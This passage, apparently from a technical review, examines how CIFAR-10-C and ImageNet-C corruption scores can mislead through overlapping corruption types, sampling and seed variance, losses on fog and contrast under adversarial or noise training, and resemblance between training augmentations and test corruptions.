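The superscripts *m*₁ and *m*₂ mark the copies trained on *c*₁ and *c*₂, and "std" marks the copy trained on clean images. Each fraction divides the gain from training on the other corruption by the gain from training on the corruption being tested. Suppose *c*₁ is a noise and *c*₂ a blur. Training on the blur raises the blur score from 0.60 to 0.90, and training on the noise raises it to 0.72, so the first fraction is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. If training on the noise raises the noise score from 0.50 to 0.90 and training on the blur raises it to 0.60, the second fraction is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. The overlapping score is then about 0.33. It is 1 when the two corruptions are the same,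 and 0 when training on either one does not help with the other.

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of the 15 ImageNet-C types, using images from 100 of the 1,000 classes. This took thirty trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor. The noise types overlapped strongly with each other. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped substantially. Two network architectures gave very similar results.

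They then split the 15 types into a group of eight that overlapped most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and a group of the other seven. The table gives the mean corruption errors of five versions of ResNet-50, where lower is better.

| Training method | Noise, blur and pixelation (8 types) | Other types (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 |
| Stylised images | 71 | 68 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 |
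| ANT | 60 | 68 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 |

AugMix combines several altered copies of each training image, and ANT adds noise that a second network learns to make harmful. All four special methods improved more on the eight overlapping types than on the other seven. Laugros and colleagues attribute this directly to the benchmark's imbalance, since researchers judged their methods on ImageNet-C. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because ANT trains on noise and would have improved most on noise whatever benchmark its developers had used.

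The table shows how much a comparison depends on the list of corruption types. ANT has a mean of 63.7 over all 15 types and AugMix has 65.5, so ANT looks better. The eight overlapping types make up 53% of the weight in that mean. If they made up less than a third, AugMix would lead.

A benchmark can unintentionally give a property extra weight by including several similar corruptions. Three of the 15 corruption types are noise, so a method that makes a network 10 points more accurate on every kind of pixel noise raises the mean by 2 points. A method that gains 10 points on fog alone raises it by 0.7. Adding a fourth kind of noise would widen the difference without any change in the networks. Training on a distortion can raise the mean even if that distortion isn't on the list. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and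 Xie (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves, and its accuracy on motion blur improved although it wasn't trained on motion blur.

The mean gives zero weight to corruptions missing from the list. Laugros and colleagues found two that had no overlap with any ImageNet-C type: a border of uniform value around the image and a square of uniform value at a random position. ANT and DeepAugment did much better than the standard network on the benchmark but worse under the square, with corruption errors of 71 and 72, compared with 63 for the standard network.

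A follow-up by the same researchers, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlaps. Across 21 networks, the mean correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 within a category and 0.10 across categories. The researchers also compared results on many sets of 12 corruptions with the same networks' losses on five image collections with natural distribution shifts. Balanced sets, with two corruptions from each category, had a mean correlation of 0.740 with those losses, only slightly higher than the 0.680 for the most uneven sets.

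Both studies used ImageNet images, so the exact overlaps on CIFAR-10-C may differ.

### Ten thousand photographs, however many corruptions

A mean also has sampling error. At 75% accuracy, the standard error for one combination of corruption type and severity level is 0.43 percentage points. If each of the 75 combinations used different photographs, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.43 / √75 = 0.05 points. The actual standard error is larger because all the combinations use the same photographs.

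The correct standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the 10,000 per-photograph scores divided by 100, where each score is the share of a photograph's 75 corrupted versions that the classifier labels correctly. If the classifier got either every version of a photograph right or every version wrong, for all photographs, the standard error would be 0.43 percentage points, the same as with only one corruption. Real classifiers have standard errors between 0.05 and 0.43 points, and the individual predictions are enough to calculate the exact value.

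When two classifiers share a test set, part of this error cancels, because a blurry or oddly cropped photograph tends to be hard for both. The evaluator can subtract one classifier's score from the other's for each photograph and use the standard deviation of these differences to calculate the standard error of the gap between the two means. A standard deviation of 20 points, for example, would give a standard error of 0.2 points. Readers usually cannot do this because papers rarely publish individual predictions.

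### The same method, trained again

Sampling error comes from the choice of test images for a fixed network, but training is also random. A seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines the network's initial parameters and the order of the training images, so a different seed produces a different network. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing a single random bit produced about as much variation between ImageNet networks as all the usual sources of randomness combined.

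Clean accuracy tends to vary little between seeds. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50 seeds, starting from a pre-trained network, and got accuracies from 75.25% to 75.69%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. He found more variation on CIFAR-10. Some of this variation may be luck with the test images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better, on average, on a second.

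Corruption accuracy can vary much more. *Suppress and Diversify* trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with its own method and eight different seeds. Clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5% (standard deviation 0.14 points), but accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% (standard deviation 1.0 points). Sampling error is at most about 0.2 points with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so it cannot explain the larger deviation. The eight networks differed in how well they handled corruption, and this difference could not be seen in their clean accuracies. All eight scored above the ordinary network's 32.9%, so the method probably helps, but the reported gain would have been 1.3 points with only the first seed and 4.7 points with only the eighth. The method makes random changes to the network, which may make it less stable than ordinary training.

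*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already found the same pattern in groups of 50 and 30 networks, with the networks in each group trained identically except for the random seed. Accuracy on individual ImageNet-C corruption types varied more than accuracy on the ordinary test set, and the two were only weakly correlated. Choosing the seed with the best clean accuracy therefore won't reliably find the one with the best corruption accuracy.

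### A gain of 0.57 points

In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) combine adversarial training with a learned reference point, or prototype, for each class. A ResNet-18 trained this way had a mean accuracy of 76.73% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 76.16% for ordinary adversarial training, the best of the four methods they compared it with. They conclude that their method effectively improves performance under common corruptions, but the 0.57-point difference is small enough for the points above about averaging to matter.

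The mean covers 19 corruption types instead of 15, but that probably doesn't change which classifier leads. The gain on the 15 test types would disappear only if the average gain on the four extra types were at least 2.7 points.

Sampling error is a more serious problem. If the two networks' results were independent, and each network classified either all versions of a photograph correctly or none of them, the gap would have a standard error of 0.60 points, slightly more than the gap itself. The true standard error is lower because both networks were tested on the same photographs, but the paper doesn't give the individual results needed to compute it. The new method did better at all five severity levels, but these are not independent confirmations, because the same two networks classified the same photographs at each level.

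Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues report one result per method, without repeated runs or error bars, so the variation between seeds is unknown. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) gives the closest measurement, a standard deviation of 0.27 points in clean accuracy over five runs of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Those runs used a version of CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, in which some classes have few training images. If corruption accuracy varied as much here, two equally good methods would differ by at least the reported gain of 0.57 points about one time in seven. With the standard deviation of 1.0 from *Suppress and Diversify*, they would differ by that much about two times in three. The gain would exceed two standard deviations of such a difference only if single runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points or less.

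A few repeated runs might not be enough to distinguish a difference of 0.57 points from zero. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared versions of a model on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, using three seeds for each version. One difference of 0.10 points had a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. An interval of the same width centered on 0.57 would also include zero.

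Clean accuracy also rose, from 83.78% to 84.63%, which is more than the 0.57-point gain on corrupted images. Corruption therefore lowers accuracy by 7.62 points with ordinary adversarial training and by 7.90 points with the new method. Even if the 0.57-point gain is real, it is what one would expect from a network that is slightly better on all images, and it is no evidence that the network is more robust to corruption.

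### When a single mean is the right summary

The best reason to report a mean over corruption types is that someone else chose it in advance. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard benchmark partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". Suppose two classifiers are equally good, and chance alone makes their accuracies differ on each of 15 types with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the 15 differences were independent, an author who reported only the most favourable type could expect a lead of about 1.0 point. Overlap between types would reduce this somewhat. The expected lead in the mean over all 15 is zero, because the author can't select which types to report. Croce and colleagues follow the same principle in RobustBench, which applies all 15 types at all five severity levels to every image.

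That argument supports fixing the weights in advance but doesn't determine their values. A mean can predict accuracy in use only if each corruption type's weight matches its share of the images the classifier will process. The unweighted mean is exactly right only if all 15 types and all five severity levels occur equally often, which is unlikely with any camera. An average over attacks needs the same kind of justification.

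The mean over corruption types also gives uncorrupted images no weight. Suppose network P has 95% clean accuracy and 74% corruption accuracy, while network Q has 87% and 78%. Q leads by 4 points on CIFAR-10-C, but if one image in ten is corrupted, P will be right 92.9% of the time and Q 86.1%. Q is more accurate overall only if more than two thirds of the images are corrupted.

Equal weights are a reasonable convention for comparing training methods in general, as long as nobody reads the mean as a forecast of accuracy in a particular use. The mean can rise while accuracy falls on the corruption type that matters for that use. This is a practical concern for adversarially trained networks used in fog, because Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that ℓ∞ adversarial training can sharply reduce accuracy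 on fog and contrast.

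## Methods that raise the mean while losing accuracy on fog, contrast or brightness

Adversarial training can raise a network's mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C while lowering its accuracy on nearly half of the corruption types averaged. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and measured their accuracy on each corruption type over all five severity levels. Their methods included Gaussian noise augmentation, which adds noise with a standard deviation drawn between 0 and 0.1 to every training image, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations. The table orders the corruption types by the effect of adversarial training, from the largest loss to the largest gain.

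| | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Elastic transformation | 86.0% | 84.3% | 81.8% | 87.3% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 92.3% |
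| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 89.9% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
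| Mean of 15 types | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

These are not quite the usual 15 test types, because speckle noise and Gaussian blur take the place of Gaussian noise and frost.

Adversarial training raised mean accuracy by 3.7 points, with gains on eight corruption types and losses on seven. Gaussian noise augmentation raised the mean by 5.6 points but lowered accuracy by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. Someone who chose the noise-trained network for its higher mean would get one that mislabels 43% of the low-contrast images, compared with 18% for the standard network.

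The two summary scores also give opposite results for adversarial training, which improves the mean but has an mCE of 108, worse than the standard network's 100. The standard network is the baseline for mCE, and it makes few errors on brightness (5.1%) and fog (10.0%). The adversarially trained network makes about 2.6 times as many errors on brightness and 2.7 times as many on fog. Its mCE over the other 13 corruption types would be 84.

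Part of the accuracy lost on each corruption type is also lost on clean images. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9.0 points, more than it lowered accuracy on any corruption type except fog. Brightness changes reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 0.2 points from its own clean accuracy, compared with 1.3 for the standard network. Fog reduced it by 14.6 points, compared with 6.3. The adversarially trained network is therefore less accurate on brightness because it is less accurate in general, but it is also less robust to fog. Gaussian noise augmentation lowered clean accuracy by only 2.6 points, too little to explain its losses on fog and contrast.

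### The earlier result on severe contrast

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and Gaussian noise augmentation both raise the overall score but greatly reduce accuracy on fog and contrast. Adversarial training was better on every kind of blur, and Gaussian noise augmentation was better on noise. Yin and colleagues quote this work's result for the most severe contrast corruption, where adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

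The size of that fall is uncertain. The standard network of Yin and colleagues averages 82.3% on contrast over all five levels, so its accuracy at level 5 should be lower, probably much lower. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, measured 33.9% at level 5 for ResNet-18 networks. Ford and colleagues computed their corruptions in memory instead of reading them from the released files, and their level 5 contrast was probably milder than the released version. On ImageNet, they found that one network was 57% accurate on level 5 Gaussian noise computed in memory but 10% accurate on the released files, which add JPEG compression.

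The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because the same pattern appears with other networks and larger images. When Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on noisy ImageNet images, its mean accuracy on ImageNet-C corruptions rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% on Gaussian noise, but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast.

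### Corruptions as sums of waves

Yin and colleagues attribute the losses to the spatial frequencies each corruption changes. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with a direction, a strength and a frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles across the image. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes over large areas, such as a bright sky above a dark sea. High-frequency waves describe differences between neighbouring pixels, such as fine texture. In a row of four pixels, the change (10, 10, −10, −10) is a low-frequency wave, while (10, −10, 10, −10) has the highest possible frequency.

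To describe a corruption *c*, they subtract the original image from the corrupted one, transform the difference, and average the strength of each wave over the test images:

$$S(i,j)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big|\mathcal{F}\big(c(x)-x\big)[i,j]\big|\Big]$$

Here 𝓕 is the Fourier transform, and *i* and *j* are the wave's vertical and horizontal frequencies. Together, these averages make up the corruption's spectrum.

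Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, so its energy (the squared strength of the waves) spreads evenly over all frequencies. It is a high-frequency corruption only compared with photographs, which have most of their energy at low frequencies. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 frequency components per colour channel, so the nine lowest contain less than 1% of the noise energy. Blur removes fine detail, so the difference between the blurred and original images also has a large high-frequency part.

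Fog changes an image gradually over large areas, so its energy is mostly at low frequencies. For contrast, the same result follows from the definition. If the corruption keeps a share *k* of the contrast and *m* is the mean of the colour channel, then

$$c(x)-x=\big(m+k(x-m)\big)-x=-(1-k)(x-m)$$

Lowering an image's contrast amounts to adding a constant and a weaker, negative copy of the image. Apart from the constant, the change therefore has the same mostly low-frequency spectrum as the image.

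### Which frequencies a network depends on

Yin and colleagues measured a network's sensitivity to each frequency by adding a single wave of that frequency, with an ℓ2 norm of 4, to 1,000 test images and recording the error rate. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The networks with noise or adversarial training were much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones.

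A second test used random noise restricted to a band of frequencies and scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 8. The standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two networks when the noise contained only the nine lowest-frequency components, but it did far worse than them when the noise contained high frequencies.

The proposed cause is that noise makes fine detail less reliable for predicting the label during training, so the network can lower its loss by relying on smoother patterns, which survive noise and blur. It then has fewer other features to use when fog or low contrast alters these patterns. Adversarial training would work in a similar way, because the perturbations that PGD finds for a standard network contain more high-frequency energy than photographs do.

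Yin and colleagues tested this cause without any noise or attack by training a network behind a filter that removes high frequencies from every image, which forces it to use the low ones. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% on Gaussian blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise. It fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. Clean accuracy fell by only 3.9 points. This is good evidence that reliance on low frequencies can produce the trade-off, although it doesn't prove that adversarial training produces it in the same way.

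### Training on low-frequency noise made fog worse

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should make a network better at fog. Yin and colleagues tried this with "fog noise", random noise whose strength at each frequency matches that of the fog corruption. Accuracy on fog fell at every severity level:

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
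| Standard training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The training made the network more robust to individual low-frequency waves on the sensitivity measure, as intended, but it didn't help with fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that low and high frequencies are not interchangeable, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than smooth patterns. Another possible reason is that a spectrum records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up, so two corruptions with the same spectrum can look different.

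The loss of accuracy on contrast is also hard to explain by frequency. By the formula above, reducing contrast weakens every wave in the image by the same proportion, apart from the constant part, so a network that relies on low frequencies loses no larger a share of its signal than one that relies on high frequencies. A simpler possible explanation is that noise training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns. At level 5, the contrast corruption leaves a range of pixel values only about one and a half times the typical shift from the strongest training noise. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

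Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, provide the strongest evidence against a purely frequency-based account. They measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the image and calculating the share of its energy in each frequency band. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies, which agrees with the earlier tests. But they also trained a network with a penalty on the share of gradient energy outside the lowest frequencies, which pushes the network towards low frequencies without using any attack.

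They tested both networks on images from 25 ImageNet classes, with corruptions at severity 2. The last column gives accuracy on images filtered to keep only the lowest frequencies.

| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% | 54.2% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% | 54.3% |
| Low-frequency penalty | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 67.8% |

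The filtered result for the low-frequency penalty comes from a version with half the penalty strength, which scored 43.5% on fog and 42.4% on contrast. The penalty made the network better at using low frequencies, but its accuracy barely fell on fog and rose on contrast. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 31 points on fog and 22 on contrast. So greater sensitivity to low frequencies is not enough to cause the losses, at least on these larger images.

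A corruption's frequency still helps predict whether a model will handle it better after noise or adversarial training. Yin and colleagues describe the connection as strongest for high-frequency corruptions. Frequency predicts the losses on fog and contrast less well, and adding low-frequency noise to the training images is not enough to fix them.

### Losses inside a group mean

The ResNet-18 results in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* show that a mean for each of the four corruption groups can still leave out large differences between corruption types, though four means seem like a reasonable compromise between a single score and 15 separate ones. The group means below are calculated from the paper's per-type figures.

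| | Standard | Gaussian noise | ℓ2 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 52.9% | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| Blur (4 types) | 74.8% | 75.7% | 83.2% |
| Weather (4 types) | 86.3% | 83.9% | 85.8% |
| Digital (4 types) | 79.2% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| Mean of 15 types | 74.6% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 71.5% | 77.5% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 58.4% | 63.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 91.0% | 92.0% |

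Adversarial training raised the digital mean by 3.4 points, although accuracy on contrast, one of the four digital types, fell by 12.9. Gains of 13.2 points on pixelation and 10.9 on JPEG compression more than offset that loss. In the weather group, gains on snow and frost offset most of an 11-point loss on fog. According to the study's text, adversarial training improved all four groups, but its per-type figures give a weather mean about half a point below that of standard training.

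Adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog, contrast and brightness but raised it on the other 12 corruption types. Accuracy on brightness fell by 1.3 points, slightly less than clean accuracy, which fell from 95.1% to 93.6%. The losses on fog and contrast were far larger and occurred at every training ε the researchers tried.

Gaussian noise augmentation raised mean accuracy on the noise corruptions by almost 32 points but lowered the weather mean by 2.4 points and the digital mean by 0.5. Accuracy on individual corruption types changed much more, in both directions. Within the digital group alone, it rose 10.7 points on pixelation and fell 18.0 on contrast.

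Some of these drops in accuracy come from how the noise was used. The network in the table was trained only on noisy images, all with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. Its loss was lowest at about that noise level and higher on less noisy images. A second network, trained on half clean images and half images with stronger noise, had a higher mean accuracy of 85.0%. It was also more accurate on fog (78.7%) and contrast (66.3%), but both figures were still about 10 points below those for standard training.

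Two methods with nearly the same mean can differ widely on fog. AdvProp is a form of adversarial training that mixes clean and attacked images and normalises the two kinds separately inside the network. Its mean was 82.9%, half a point below that of ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training. Compared with that method, it scored almost 11 points higher on fog, at 88.2%, and 6.4 points lower on Gaussian noise.

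### Adapting to the test images

Test-time adaptation changes a network while it classifies test images. A common version uses batch normalization, a step in many networks that subtracts the mean of each internal feature and divides by its standard deviation. These means and standard deviations are normally stored during training, but an adapted network recomputes them on each batch of test images, without labels.

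Zhang and colleagues compared the two on the 15 standard CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 5, averaging over three ResNet-18 networks. The accuracies below come from the same held-out images.

| | Unchanged network | Recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 types | 57.5% | 78.0% |
| Contrast | 33.9% | 86.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 25.8% | 66.2% |
| Fog | 73.5% | 84.7% |
| Elastic transformation | 76.8% | 76.6% |
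| Brightness | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| JPEG compression | 73.1% | 71.4% |

Mean accuracy rose by 20.5 points, and accuracy improved on 12 of the 15 corruption types. It rose by 53 points on contrast, probably because dividing by the batch's own standard deviation restores features that low contrast has weakened. Accuracy fell slightly on brightness, JPEG compression and elastic transformation. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the results for each corruption type varied between networks, so the 0.6-point loss on brightness could be due to chance. The 1.7-point loss on JPEG compression is more likely to be real, though it is far smaller than the gain in the mean.

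An adapted network labels each image partly based on the other images in the batch. The adapted network's corruption score therefore depends on the adaptation rule and the order of the images as well as the network, whereas an ordinary corruption score describes how a fixed network labels each image.

The order in which images arrive can matter more than the corruption. Zhang and colleagues also tested adaptation on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, using a network trained on the photographs. Their version recomputed the normalisation statistics and averaged each prediction with the one for the mirrored image. When images arrived grouped by class, accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged network. A batch of mostly dogs has the feature statistics of dogs, and normalising with them removes some of the information that identifies the class. The controller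 they propose, which uses a few labelled images to decide when to adapt, prevented this drop, but its accuracy of 51.3% on the same stream was only slightly higher than the unchanged network's.

### Training that improves most types

A method can raise the mean without losing accuracy on fog or contrast. In Yin and colleagues' results, AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruption types, including gains of 4.7 points on fog, 13.0 on contrast and 1.4 on brightness. Accuracy fell only on pixelation, by 2.5 points, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Yin and colleagues had removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests those directly. AutoAugment's developers had tuned it for clean accuracy.

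The noise-trained network was more accurate than the AutoAugment network on some corruptions, by 14 points on shot noise and 19 on pixelation. On ImageNet, AutoAugment improved accuracy over standard training on 11 of 12 corruption types, including fog (57.2% to 65.3%) and contrast (44.5% to 56.6%), but reduced it on zoom blur (36.6% to 34.0%).

Yin and colleagues attribute the broad gains to the variety of the transformations. They also trained networks on all the available corruptions except one and tested each network on the type it had not seen. Of the 13 types tested this way, accuracy improved over standard training on 12 and fell only on brightness, by 0.9 points. Contrast rose from 82.3% to 90.2%, but fog rose by only 0.6 points. The test is easier for noise and blur, because the training set still includes types very similar to the one left out.

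AugMix also uses varied transformations. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, it has a higher mean accuracy than adversarial training, at 86.9%, or 88.6% with an added term that rewards consistent predictions across altered copies of an image. Without that term, AugMix beat standard training at every severity level, with 92.2% against 87.6% at level 1 and 78.8% against 57.9% at level 5. These figures average over corruption types, so they don't show whether AugMix improved accuracy on fog or contrast. The ℓ2 adversarially trained network also beat standard training at all five severity levels, but lost 11 points on fog and 13 on contrast.

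## Whether CIFAR-10-C scores predict accuracy on other images

AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of 15 corruption types, so it is tempting to conclude that it makes networks robust to corruption in general. But the types in CIFAR-10-C are a small, hand-picked sample of everything that can go wrong with an image. A high mean says something about other images only if four further assumptions hold:

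- The training images did not already contain something close to the test corruptions.
- Accuracy on the 15 types is a good guide to accuracy on other artificial corruptions.
- Artificial corruptions affect a network in much the same way as real ones, so that simulated blur can stand in for a badly focused lens.
- The network leads because it is more robust, and not just because it classifies all images better.

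Researchers have tested each assumption, and each fails for at least some methods.

### Training images that resemble the test corruptions

The clearest overlap between training and test corruptions is Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15 types in CIFAR-10-C. RobustBench lists a network trained on Gaussian noise at 85.04% corruption accuracy, with a note that CIFAR-10-C contains the same noise. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* points out that leaving Gaussian noise out of the mean would not be enough, because training on it also affects accuracy on the other noise types.

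That paper's other noise-trained network was trained only on noisy images. Its mean accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruption types was 79.4%, compared with 80.1% for standard training, so its whole gain on the benchmark came from the noise corruptions.

Other overlaps are harder to spot. Mintun and colleagues found that overlaying shifted copies of an image helps with motion blur, although this operation doesn't blur the image. AugMix includes an operation that reduces the number of colour levels, and Rusak and colleagues noted that the result looks like JPEG compression. Researchers can also fit a method to the test corruptions by tuning its settings on them. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* describes tuning on the 15 test types and reports that tuning on the four validation types led to the same results.

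Mintun and colleagues found a way to measure such resemblances. They trained a WideResNet-40-2, a convolutional network, with ordinary cropping and flipping, and used the output of its last hidden layer, *h*(*x*), as a description of the image *x*. Any transformation *t*, whether a training augmentation or a test corruption, then has a position given by the average shift it causes in those features:

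$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big]$$

The distance between a training method and a corruption type *c* is the distance from *c* to the nearest augmentation in a large sample *A* from that method:

$$d(A,c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}[f(c)]\big\|_2$$

The expectation averages over random versions of the corruption. Suppose the features were two numbers and a blur shifted them by (3, 1). Suppose also that a method's three augmentations shifted them by (0, 2), (3, 0) and (−1, −1). The nearest augmentation's shift is 1 away from the blur's, while the average of the three shifts is about 2.4 away.

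Mintun and colleagues use the nearest augmentation because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

They then trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine simple operations, and compared each scheme's distance from a corruption type with its error on that type. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but was only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation.

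A weakness of these correlations is that a scheme with more operations is both more varied and more likely to contain something close to any given corruption. In another experiment, which controls for this better, they drew 100,000 augmentations from AugMix and trained networks on only those closest to the test corruptions or only those farthest from them. Training on the closest gave accuracy about 1 point higher than ordinary AugMix, and training on the farthest gave accuracy about 5 points lower. Resemblance to the test corruptions can therefore change a score by several points even when the basic operations stay the same.

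### Fitting one noise strength

Training on a corruption from the test set doesn't guarantee robustness to that corruption at other strengths. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, nearly every noisy training image is at an ℓ2 distance of about 2.77 from its original. A network trained only on such images learns to classify well at that distance, but its training doesn't ensure that it does so at smaller distances, where the clean and slightly noisy images are.

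This would explain why the network trained only on noisy images did best on noise close to the strength it was trained on. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports that this network reached 80.5% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 85.0% for a network trained with noise on half the images in each batch. The second network also had higher clean accuracy, at 93.2% compared with 92.5%. Its noise was twice as strong, so the clean half may not explain the whole 4.5-point gain. But the researchers chose the best of five noise strengths for each version, so no other strength on their list would have given the first network a higher score.

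The effect was larger on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of the ImageNet classes. Corruption accuracy was 47.5% with standard training, 46.7% with noise added to every training image and 55.2% with noise added to half of them. Someone who tried only noise on every image would conclude that noise training doesn't help on this dataset.

### Ten corruptions unlike the original fifteen

If resemblance explains part of a method's score, the score should fall on corruptions that do not resemble the original ones. Mintun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-C-bar to test this. They wrote 30 new corruptions, based on image filters and noise patterns available online, and made ten strengths of each. They assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions, on which a network with ordinary training had about the same average error as on CIFAR-10-C. In each set, they measured each corruption's distance from the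 nearest one in CIFAR-10-C, and they kept the ten that contributed most to the distance on average.

The resulting corruptions include brown noise, a checkerboard of blocked-out squares, ripples, bright and dark sparkles, and chromatic aberration, the colour fringes a lens can produce. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results, so they did not choose corruptions to make a particular method score badly.

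The table gives average accuracies over ten training runs of a WideResNet-40-2. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images. The last column is calculated from the per-type results and leaves out blue noise, one of the ten new corruptions.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | Change | CIFAR-10-C-bar without blue noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cropping and flipping | 73.0% | 72.9% | −0.1 | 74.6% |
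| AutoAugment | 80.6% | 79.0% | −1.6 | 78.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 83.0% | 76.2% | −6.8 | 74.5% |
| AugMix | 88.9% | 84.0% | −4.9 | 83.3% |

(One of the paper's tables prints AugMix's loss as 5.9 points, but the error rates next to it give 4.9.)

On the new benchmark, every method kept some of the advantage over ordinary training that it had on CIFAR-10-C. AutoAugment kept 6.1 of its 7.6 points and AugMix kept 11.1 of 15.9, but Patch Gaussian kept only 3.3 of 10.0. As a result, Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C but loses to it on the new benchmark.

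Patch Gaussian's 3.3-point advantage over ordinary training comes entirely from blue noise, on which it raises accuracy from 57.1% to 91.0%. On chromatic aberration, it lowers accuracy from 57.1% to 40.5%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their distance measure may not have detected the similarity. With blue noise excluded, AugMix still leads ordinary training by almost 9 points, which is good evidence that it helps with corruptions it was not designed around.

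The ImageNet version of the test gave similar results. Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. Five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no similar drop, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 3.4. The new corruptions are therefore unlikely to be simply harder for every good network.

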